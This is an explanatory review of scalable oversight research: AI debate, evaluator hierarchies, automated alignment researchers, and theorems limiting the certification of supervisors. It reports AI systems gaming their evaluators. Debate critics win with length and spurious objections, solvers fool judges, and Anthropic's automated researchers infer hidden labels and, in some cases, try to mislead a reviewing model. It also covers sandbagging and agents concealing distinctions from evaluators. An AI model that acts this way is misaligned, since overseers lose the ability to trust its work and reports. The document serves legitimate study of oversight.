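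The main theorem has two halves. Suppose Alice knows the correct answer to every subclaim, her argument is ρ-stable and the debate breaks claims down d times. On all but a small share of questions, she can then expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. The other half limits what she can gain by answering wrongly. For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob, using only moderately more computation than she does, who keeps her average payoff to at most

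(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small margin that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. An Alice who is right on 80% of questions can therefore earn about 80% of the honest payoff, and answering correctly pays best.

Only the guarantee for honest arguments needs stability. If Alice can defend a true answer only with an unstable argument, she loses, so a correct answer is rejected but no wrong answer is rewarded. Obfuscation then mainly makes debate less useful rather than less safe, which would be a considerable improvement if training could achieve it.

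The proof does not show that it can. To establish that a suitable Bob exists, the proof uses a procedure that consults the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The theory is also still changing. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability incorrectly.

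### What debate experiments have found

The 2018 proposal included one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest agent took turns choosing them, each arguing for a different digit, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the dishonest agent had to commit to its false answer in advance. If it could change its answer during the game, accuracy was 74.4%.

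Researchers later moved to written debates about short stories. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described an experiment for which his team hired half of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not, and both could show the judge verified quotations. The team compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

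Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with AI debaters, whose performance they improved through prompting. As the debaters became better at winning, the judge became more accurate. Under consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultant improved, although Michael cautioned that the AI judge in that comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks, with a weaker model judging stronger ones. They found smaller gains over consultancy, and little or no gain where the judge could already see all the information.

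The difference matters for a hierarchy of evaluators. A judge who hasn't read the story benefits from anything that brings out the right quotation. When the judge can see everything but is less capable than the debaters, they have to help it reason, which is harder and closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give a plausible account of when debate helps a judge of this kind. They paired five debater models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. In three pairings, the judge's labels scored roughly 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, on a measure that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. In the other two, debate made no difference. Debate helped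 where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings is a small sample, and the three where debate helped also used the most capable models. Later rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so the gain came from a single round of criticism, which resembles one level of evaluation assistance.

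All these AI debaters were only prompted to debate. Training them puts far more pressure on the judge, because they can learn whatever the judge tends to believe. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model through self-play to debate the short stories, and trained a judge to give well-calibrated verdicts. According to Michael, debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

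In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could also improve the answers of the model in training. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but kept those answers out of the training signal. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them, while a smaller, frozen Gemini model judged each solution by voting on it eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remainder.

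| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, though the absolute gain was only two points. After accuracy peaked, a solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic helped both the accuracy and the quality of the judge's verdicts stay high for much longer. This matters more than the two-point gain because in a real application nobody would know when accuracy had peaked. The solver began to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but a further round of debate made up for this.

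These results required a limit on how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words, though this left the critic less room to explain its objections. They think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) on easier problems, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. An opponent can therefore reduce reward hacking by the agent being evaluated, but it can also start hacking its own reward.

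Human judges also have weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Rewriting one side's arguments in a more manipulative style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or not. The study used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure does not describe rhetoric in general. People were also right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may account for some of the gap.

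People may still be better judges than small models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) draws that contrast and also tests panels of several judges, a remedy that Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. If the contrast holds, a builder cannot assume that results with human judges carry over to the model that replaces them during training.

### Incentives for evaluators

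Supporters of this view argue that recursive reward modelling does not reliably reward each evaluator for reporting what it knows. An agent that lets a false claim pass in a debate loses the game, whereas an assistant that does the same loses reward only if the person rating it notices. Irving and colleagues draw a related contrast with iterated amplification, which trains a model to ask the questions a person would ask. They argue that debate can still work when no person could think of the right question, because the opponent is rewarded for finding it.

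Leike's separate verdicts and random rechecks for each assistant are a partial answer. An assistant rewarded this way gains nothing from an objection that its rater recognises as false, whereas a debating critic gains from any objection that the judge believes. That is how the critics in the 2026 experiments learned to win with length and spurious complaints. Both incentives depend on accurate verdicts. Builders can also combine the two approaches, since an assistant that has to find the worst weakness in a plan is already an opponent of the agent that wrote it.

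The remaining disagreement is about whether people can more reliably judge who won a debate or how good each statement is. Irving and colleagues considered using a fresh agent for every statement, so that no agent would have a motive to defend a lie told earlier in the debate. This would bring debate closer to a hierarchy of separately rewarded evaluators. They worried that the judge would then have to rate each statement on its own merits, and that an amateur who can easily see who won a game of Go may have no idea which moves were mistakes. Leike and colleagues need people to make that kind of judgement at every level of their hierarchy.

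## The view that a short hierarchy is enough if its evaluators are tested against known answers

A human rater can miss a flaw and a debate judge can believe a false objection, and in both cases training rewards the mistake. To depend less on such verdicts, some builders train an evaluator on cases where they already know the right answer, test it on more cases of the same kind, and then use it to train an agent. The known answer may be an expert's grade for a proof, the output of a program that anyone can run, or a recorded success or failure in a simulated world. If the evaluator does well on these tests, two or three levels may be enough, because it doesn't need another level above it to check its work.

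### Grading proofs and checking the grades

Competition problems with numerical answers are easy to mark automatically, and training on such marks has made language models very good at them. But a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and many proofs don't end in a number. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way often accept wrong proofs, including some with obvious errors. The researchers, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, built a hierarchy with three roles. A meta-evaluator, A(1), checks the criticisms made by a verifier, A(2), which grades the proofs of a writer, A(3).

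1. The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model draft and revise proofs for them. Mathematicians graded a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0.
2. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list the flaws in a proof and predict the mathematicians' grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two grades.
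3. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the verifier's reports. They looked at whether the listed flaws were real and whether they justified the grade. These scores trained the meta-evaluator.
4. The team trained the verifier again, this time multiplying its reward by the meta-evaluator's score for the report.
5. The verifier's grades became the reward for the proof writer.
6. The improved writer produced new proofs, some with flaws that the verifier did not reliably catch. With correct labels, these proofs became training data for the next version of the verifier.

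Steps 3 and 4 close a loophole. In step 2, a verifier that fails a bad proof earns the full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. Once the team multiplied the two scores, an invented flaw could reduce the reward to zero. The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed as accurate. However, the meta-evaluator produced both quality scores as well as the training signal, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-evaluator tends to accept.

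The proof writer had a similar problem. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found errors. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research blames reinforcement learning for this kind of behaviour, because a model that points out problems in its own work gets penalised. Shao and colleagues changed the incentive. Provided the answer had the required format, the writer's reward was

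0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned grade) × (quality of the self-assessment)

A rigorous proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. A worthless proof that the writer presents as correct scores 0, but the same proof scores 0.24 if the writer accurately describes its flaws. The writer therefore gains something by admitting an error and much more by fixing it.

At first in step 6, mathematicians graded the new proofs with several of the verifier's reports in front of them. They mostly had to confirm or reject reported flaws, which Shao and colleagues found easier than looking for flaws from scratch. This is the meta-evaluator's task, and the team automated it by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-evaluator vote on every report that claimed a flaw. If enough confirmed reports agreed on the lowest grade, the proof got that grade.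 If the meta-evaluator confirmed no flaws, the proof got 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. The team reports that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

Repeated checking works for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 attempts will all miss it about one time in 1,000. If the verifier can't detect the flaw at all, more attempts don't help, and the bad proof enters the training data labelled as correct. From that point on, the verifier was learning from its own judgements, and only the quality checks linked them to the mathematicians' judgements.

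The final tests were a stronger check. For each competition problem, the model kept a pool of candidate proofs, assessed each 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs.

| Competition | Fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on a fifth | 73.8% |
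| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the last | 98.3% |

The first two results were good enough for gold medals, and the third, 118 points out of 120, beat the best human score of 90. For a builder of evaluators, it matters more that the model's proofs passed all 64 checks on the problems it fully solved, and that on the others it typically identified real flaws in its own proofs. Its judgement therefore still matched that of experts after the human labels had stopped, at least on these 24 problems. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, so a blind spot in one role could easily have appeared in the other, but the experts would have noticed it. The hierarchy saved the experts a great deal of work, but they were able to grade all of these proofs, so the tests do not show how it would do on proofs that no mathematician can follow.

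### Questions that a program can settle

Mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, but there is no comparable standard for deciding whether a language model has a hidden objective. In July 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), a plan that proposes turning such questions into programs. Each program intervenes on the model under study, for example by changing its input, editing its internal activations or training it further, and then measures the effect.

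His example is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The program generates 20 tasks that fit a description and gives each one to the model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once unlabelled. A second language model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If replies to the unlabelled tasks score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program reports a gap. The oversight assistant that Transluce wants to build would search for task descriptions that produce such a gap.

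Transluce plans to train the assistant in three stages.

- In mid-training, which comes between a model's general training and its final tuning, the assistant learns from a large collection of programs and their outputs. It practises predicting some outputs from others. Transluce intends to generate the programs from existing research papers.
- Reinforcement learning then rewards the assistant for answers that a program confirms. This stage is meant for behaviour too rare to find without long reasoning.
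- Fine-tuning teaches the assistant to translate questions in ordinary language into programs, and to answer them.

Steinhardt gives two reasons for trusting the result. First, anyone can obtain the correct output of a program by running it, so in his view the training data "can never be 'wrong'". Second, the finished assistant would provide evidence for its claims. If it claims that a model sandbags on certain tasks, a person can run the model on those tasks and see whether the performance gap appears. This test would expose a false claim without a further evaluator.

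This is an attractive way to keep the hierarchy short, but the sandbagging program itself contains an evaluator. Running the program shows how the second model rated the replies, and those ratings may be wrong. If this model favours long replies, and the model under study writes shorter ones when it sees the evaluation label, the program would wrongly report sandbagging every time anyone ran it. People also have to decide whether a program captures the question they meant to ask. Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that programs of this kind can express any well-defined question about oversight, but people still have to define the question. A failed search also proves little, since the assistant may have missed the tasks on which the model sandbags. In July 2026 all of this was a plan, which Transluce intended to test in stages of increasing size.

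### Subtasks that nobody has marked

The final result of a long task can often be checked even when the intermediate steps cannot. For example, people can test whether a finished program works, but if an agent decides for itself how to divide the job, there are no known answers for the parts. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, train a single language model to divide a task, hand the parts to copies of itself and evaluate what the copies do, with a separate training signal for each skill.

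The signal for solving a subtask comes from a rubric, a short list of weighted success criteria. The parent agent writes the rubric before the copy starts work and cannot change it afterwards. The same model later applies it. An unfinished subtask scores 0, and a finished one scores the weighted sum of its marks on the criteria. If two criteria have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the copy fully meets the first and half meets the second, it scores 0.85.

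The researchers use known outcomes to train the model to write rubrics. They run several attempts at the same subtask from the same starting point and find out which succeeded. The model earns more reward the more consistently its rubric scores the successes above the failures by a set margin.

The third signal rewards good decomposition. If the whole task succeeds, the reward for each delegation is the fraction of the lowest-level subtasks it leads to, so a delegation that leads to six of the ten gets 0.6. If the whole task fails, every delegation gets zero.

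The researchers trained a small model with 4 billion parameters in two text games. TextCraft-Synth involves crafting items from recipes, and a program can check every subtask. In TextWorld-Sync, agents coordinate in a shared world. No program can check the subtasks in this game, so another language model judges them. In both games, a program checked whether the overall task had succeeded. The table gives the average success rates over three training runs.

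| Training signals | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for each subtask, from the program or judge | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Scores from untrained rubrics | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Scores from trained rubrics | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Trained rubrics and the decomposition reward | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Untrained rubrics helped in only one of the two games. Training them against outcomes added about nine points in TextWorld-Sync. The decomposition reward made a difference only in that game, where the subtasks depend on one another. Most of the gain came from the hardest tasks, on which success rose from 5% to 23%. The full method used the outside judge about a quarter as often as the pass-or-fail method, because it needed the judge only to train the rubrics.

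One variant that Lyu and colleagues tried supports the case for known answers especially well. It also rewarded rubrics for spreading the scores of different attempts far apart, regardless of which attempts succeeded. A rubric that ranks every failure above every success can spread the scores as widely as a good one. With this variant, success in TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.8% to 65.8%, below even the pass-or-fail method.

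In TextWorld-Sync, though, the "known" outcomes of subtasks were a language model's judgements. The final success rate improved, which suggests that these judgements were accurate enough to be useful, but the researchers could see this only because a program checked the final result. They acknowledge that a model that writes and applies its own rubrics might learn to inflate its scores, and that they tested only one small model in two artificial games.

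### Handing the rest to an automated researcher

Each of these evaluators either does work that people can check or has yet to be built. Supporters of a short hierarchy can accept this limit if they only need the hierarchy to supervise AI that does alignment research, as Leike does in his later plans. In 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", as Transformer recounts. They wanted to solve alignment for superintelligent AI this way within four years, according to the introduction to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team later collapsed, but Leike kept the goal. In *Alignment is not solved*, he adds that people must trust such a model "more than ourselves" to do the research well.

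Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the fullest argument for this route. He borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP", from "minimum viable product", for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that if people could build an aligned superintelligence by their own work alone, they could also build an alignment MVP, which is no harder, and finish the job with its help. The indirect route is therefore available whenever the direct one is. It may also be available when the direct one isn't, since people might be able to build an alignment MVP but not an aligned superintelligence on their own. If both routes are available, Carlsmith expects the indirect one to be faster. He allows that neither may be, in which case people would have to refrain from building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers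 first.

The argument compares how hard two things are to build, but it doesn't establish that people could tell when they had succeeded. Carlsmith devotes much of his essay to that problem. He distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to do good research. People have less evidence of this kind about an AI, so they have to inspect its work more closely. Carlsmith is most optimistic about empirical research, which experiments can test, and about work that people can check with formal methods. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, which people test mainly by thinking about it.

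He also distinguishes building such a researcher from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. People could read the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem, so checking wouldn't hold up the research. An AI researcher would then have to be good enough to work under supervision, a much lower bar than working without it.

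Leike would begin with alignment research whose success can already be measured. This includes methods for training a strong model under a weak supervisor, the alignment of current products (which can be scored by automated audits), and safeguards against misbehaving models (which can be tested by automated attacks). For work that is harder to measure, he suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings, and having the models replicate the most interesting ones several times.

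### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic has tried this on problems with a score. The first was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model acts as the teacher of a stronger one. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's performance − teacher's performance) / (performance with correct labels − teacher's performance)

A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The student had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Each copy of Claude could run experiments, read the others' findings on a shared forum and submit results to a server for scoring.

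Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The AI researchers reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of work across the nine copies, at a cost of about $18,000. But they could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data was in effect used to choose between methods. Scores on that data can then overstate how well a method works.

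The researchers therefore tried the methods elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary published that April, the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still double the human result. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system gained half a point, which is within the noise. The summary calls the method in that trial the most effective one, but the full account identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues tried only this method and suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences too crudely, so the trial can't show whether the best discoveries would work at that scale. The result fits their observation that the AI researchers tend to find tricks suited to particular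 data and models.

The AI researchers also gamed the score. On the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, bypassing the teacher. On the coding problems, some ran the code against tests. Others trained with many random starting values and kept the result that happened to score best, or worked out the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The human researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the system, the AIs found new ones. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified such entries. A practical weakness of tests against known answers is that they work only if the agent cannot get the answers without doing the task.

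In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, they tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks whose test questions they could not see. The human researchers kept a further benchmark secret and rejected methods that damaged the models' general abilities. Before each training run, a monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts.

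On the visible benchmarks, the best methods closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. The top method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the AI researchers had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise, evidently because a known answer from a single source was too easy to satisfy in some narrow way.

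The AI researchers also outscored 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, and took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. But the people had up to eight hours to develop a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the measures and AI researchers search for methods, rather than as a direct comparison.

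In the part of the study closest to a step up a hierarchy, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had to align a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but the two models are close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. Sonnet 5 had also optimised its data against the same audit, and Leike calls automated auditing "very imperfect", though he considers it the best measure of alignment available.

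Cheating was less common than in April. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the AI researchers' tendency to write down what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

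### Judgements without a known answer

Both tests used problems with a score, but many important judgements in alignment research have no score, such as whether an experiment measures the right thing or whether a new kind of failure is worth worrying about. An evaluator that does well on proofs and benchmarks may make these judgements badly, with no answer key to reveal it. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to such work. They add that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only after an AI agent has worked independently for days. Feedback on alignment would then arrive more slowly than feedback on capability, and progress on alignment might fall behind.

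These judgements may be impossible to separate from the rest of the work. A reader commenting below *Alignment is not solved* points out that an AI doing research makes them throughout work that seems checkable, for instance when it decides what to plot or which pattern to mention. Checking the final number wouldn't catch a poor choice about what to measure.

Carlsmith replies that people can use the checkable research to improve their evaluation of the rest. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, on how training generalises and on ways to detect an AI that is secretly working against its developers. Anthropic argues more specifically that if AI researchers found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, people could use it to train evaluators for tasks without clear answers, such as planning a research project. On this account, the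 tasks with known answers can differ from the difficult judgements, as long as they show which training methods will carry over.

Testing a short hierarchy's evaluators against known answers is a reasonable strategy, but it depends on a kind of transfer between tasks that proved unreliable in April. The best method scored 0.97 on chat replies but only 0.47 on code, and people noticed the drop because they had correct labels for both. On a task without labels, they could not compute the score that would reveal such a drop.

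Leike replies that decisions requiring research taste currently take up only a small part of his team's time, so people could keep making them and still get far more done if AI did all the engineering. This would speed up research without anyone having to trust an AI evaluator on the hardest questions, but people would remain the bottleneck for those questions.

DeepSeek's procedure might extend the method, because its first labels were expert grades rather than answers from a book. In principle, a builder could collect expert grades for alignment research, train a verifier on them and add a meta-evaluator to check the verifier's criticisms. Choosing the experts would be difficult, however. Mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof has a gap, but alignment researchers, as Carlsmith notes, disagree about which existing work in their field is any good.

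## The view that no stack of evaluators can be certified

In DeepSeek's hierarchy, mathematicians could confirm that the AI evaluators were still right. Sceptics ask what would replace them on work that no mathematician could follow. Any replacement would be another evaluator, which the builder would also need a reason to trust. A further evaluator could supply that reason only if it were trustworthy itself. This regress of evaluators arises however the builder arranges the levels.

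Transformer describes how the regress could do damage. If current models help train the next generation, they may pass on their blind spots, and an instruction to check work carefully could gradually become an instruction to make the work look carefully checked. The article compares this to Alzheimer's research, where a prominent 2006 paper containing clear evidence of fraud helped steer the field for nearly 20 years. A similar drift might take months among AI models that train their successors.

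People face the same regress with their own judgement and with every measuring instrument, and they still learn which ones to rely on, so the regress alone does not show that a hierarchy is untrustworthy. A sceptic who wants a stronger conclusion has to show that the gap at the end of the chain will always be too large to ignore. Two preprints from 2026 try to prove limits of this kind, one for programs that rewrite themselves and the other for evaluators that cannot tell certain things apart.

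### A tower of supervisors

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can guarantee that an AGI will remain safe. He defines an AGI as a system that is Turing-complete, meaning it can in principle run any computation, and that can rewrite itself without restriction.

His main tool is Rice's theorem (1953). Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could tell every safe program from every unsafe one. Take any program X and build a new program that runs X and then, if X stops, behaves safely. If X never stops, the new program never does anything, which counts as unsafe here. (If doing nothing counts as safe, the same argument works with the roles reversed.) We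 could therefore use the checker's verdict on the new program to tell whether X stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, which he treats as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. He assumes that programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour, so whether a program's safety status survives the rule also depends only on its behaviour. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and the program that does nothing is unsafe and stays unsafe, the theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its safety status will survive the rule.

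A natural response is to have a second AGI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita calls this a supervisory tower and names recursive reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification as versions of it. He argues against it in four steps.

1. A supervisor that has to reach a verdict in finite time can look at the agent's behaviour on only finitely many inputs. If the agent changes its behaviour on one of the others, the supervisor notices nothing.
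2. To avoid this blind spot, the supervisor must be able to represent everything the agent might do. It must therefore be at least as expressive as the agent, which makes it Turing-complete and, in Gumbau Mezquita's terms, an AGI.
3. If the supervisor also rewrites itself, no algorithm can guarantee in advance that it will remain a correct supervisor.
4. A supervisor for the supervisor has the same problem. However many there are, the last one has nothing behind it.

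He numbers the tower upwards from the supervised system. In the numbering used for recursive reward modelling, A(3) would be that system, A(2) would supervise A(3), and A(1) would supervise A(2), although in his tower each supervisor is at least as capable as the system it supervises. Every certificate for A(3) then depends on A(1), which nobody has certified. According to the theorem, no finite tower gives an unconditional certificate, and an infinite one doesn't either, because it has no level at which certification becomes possible.

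This leaves scalable oversight with a choice between a weak overseer, which misses violations, and a strong one, which is itself impossible to certify. Gumbau Mezquita sees no compromise between them: "the spectrum has no safe interior".

### What the theorem does not rule out

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a builder needs one that works for a particular program. For example, anyone can read the code of a program that doubles whole numbers and prove that it returns an even number for all of its infinitely many inputs. The first step of the tower argument ignores this possibility because it assumes a supervisor that sees only behaviour. The second step also requires less of a supervisor than it seems to, because Turing-completeness is a very weak requirement that ordinary programming languages meet, and it has little to do with how capable a system is.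 However, large neural networks are not written with proofs in mind, so reading the code may be of little use for the systems that worry people most.

The theorem also requires every supervisor to keep rewriting itself. In the sequential version of recursive reward modelling, people test A(1) and freeze it before they train A(2), so the theorem does not apply to A(1). Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a certificate remains valid once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. Such a system is "narrow" rather than general under his definitions, but a frozen language model can still review papers, write programs and judge arguments.

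He also accepts that one can, in principle, check a fixed finite system exhaustively, but in practice there are far too many cases. He gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Freezing an evaluator therefore means the theorem no longer rules out a lasting certificate, but nobody can obtain one by checking every case. Freezing also makes the evaluator easier to exploit, as the Atari experiments showed.

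The paper also warns that an agent that starts work as soon as it has changed will act for some time before anyone has finished checking the new version. This warning is easier to act on than the others, because builders can hold each new version back until the checks are complete. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this is slower and doesn't resolve the underlying undecidability, but a builder may find the delay acceptable.

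His proof does not establish his conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. Suppose a rule replaces every program with one that does nothing, which again counts as unsafe. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions, but no safe program stays safe, so the question is easy to answer for safe programs. The theorem holds in this case only because it also covers programs whose current safety is unknown. His conclusion is correct for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 for the input 0, and the rule makes it return for each number what it previously returned for the next one. A safe program then stays safe only if it already returned 0 for the input 1, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. Whether self-modification prevents certification therefore depends on which modifications the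 builder allows.

### Statistical confidence instead of proof

Gumbau Mezquita challenges the idea that tests can show an evaluator has a high probability of working, which would be enough for most builders. He describes a system that changes over time alongside its tests. At stage t, the testers check the inputs from 0 to t, and the system behaves correctly on those inputs and wrongly on all others. It gets a perfect score at every stage but fails on the next input. He also considers a routine in which developers certify a system at 99.9% confidence, halt it, allow one change and certify it again. He says this routine replaces an impossibility with "a silent reliability risk".

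Gumbau Mezquita's example works because the system is built around a test schedule fixed in advance. He proves his more general theorem the same way, by taking a checking method whose choice of inputs is already known and constructing a system that misbehaves on all other inputs. Testers can instead draw their inputs at random from the kind of work the system will do. If the system fails on 1% of that work, the chance that 500 random tests all miss the problem is less than 1%. Gumbau Mezquita does not claim that his example is likely to arise by accident, and he says that whether any real system will fail in this way is an empirical question.

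Random testing has serious limits of its own. A system that fails once in a million cases has a 99.95% chance of passing 500 tests, and for some tasks one failure may be too many. The estimated failure rate is also wrong if the system can recognise a test and behave better during it, or if its work changes after testing. Testers have to repeat the tests whenever the system changes, and they learn something from a test only if they can recognise a failure.

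### Distinctions an evaluator cannot draw

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a theory of this last limitation. He describes any evaluator or agent by the inputs it can tell apart. Inputs it cannot tell apart go into the same group, and the groups form a partition of all possible inputs. The theory's one axiom is that a system's response depends only on which group an input falls into, so an evaluator that cannot distinguish two pieces of work must give both the same verdict.

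Suppose an evaluator works with four programs. Program W runs correctly, X crashes, Y contains a harmless slip, and Z contains a backdoor that the evaluator mistakes for the same slip. The evaluator's partition is therefore {W}, {X}, {Y, Z}. Mahran proposes an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that looks the same to it. The table shows how two agents might respond. The first can tell all four apart but hides this. The second confuses W and X but can tell Y from Z.

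| Program sent | Replies the evaluator accepts | Reply from the agent that separates all four | Reply from the agent that confuses W and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, correct | W | W | W |
| X, crashes | X | X | W (rejected) |
| Y, harmless slip | Y or Z | Y | Y |
| Z, backdoor | Y or Z | Y | Z |

The first agent passes. An honest agent that couldn't tell Y from Z could give the same replies, so the evaluator cannot know which kind it is dealing with. The second agent has to give the same reply to W and X, so it gets one of them wrong and fails, even though it can recognise a backdoor that the evaluator misses.

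Testing can show that an agent draws at least the evaluator's distinctions, because an agent cannot act on a distinction it is unable to draw. But testing cannot show that the agent draws no others, because it can always ignore them. Mahran proves that this holds for every test the evaluator can grade, provided each input has an acceptable reply, and that no such test reveals more about what an agent can distinguish than the echo test does. Asking the agent harder questions does not help if the evaluator still cannot see the relevant difference in the replies.

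Mahran acknowledges that the conclusion is familiar. Evaluation researchers already say that tests give only lower bounds on what a model can do, usually because better prompting might have brought out more. He adds that the evaluator's own limits are another reason. Those limits can also make attempts to detect concealment backfire. If the evaluator in the example treats failure on the echo test as a sign of deception, it will accuse the second agent, which is hiding nothing, and clear the first.

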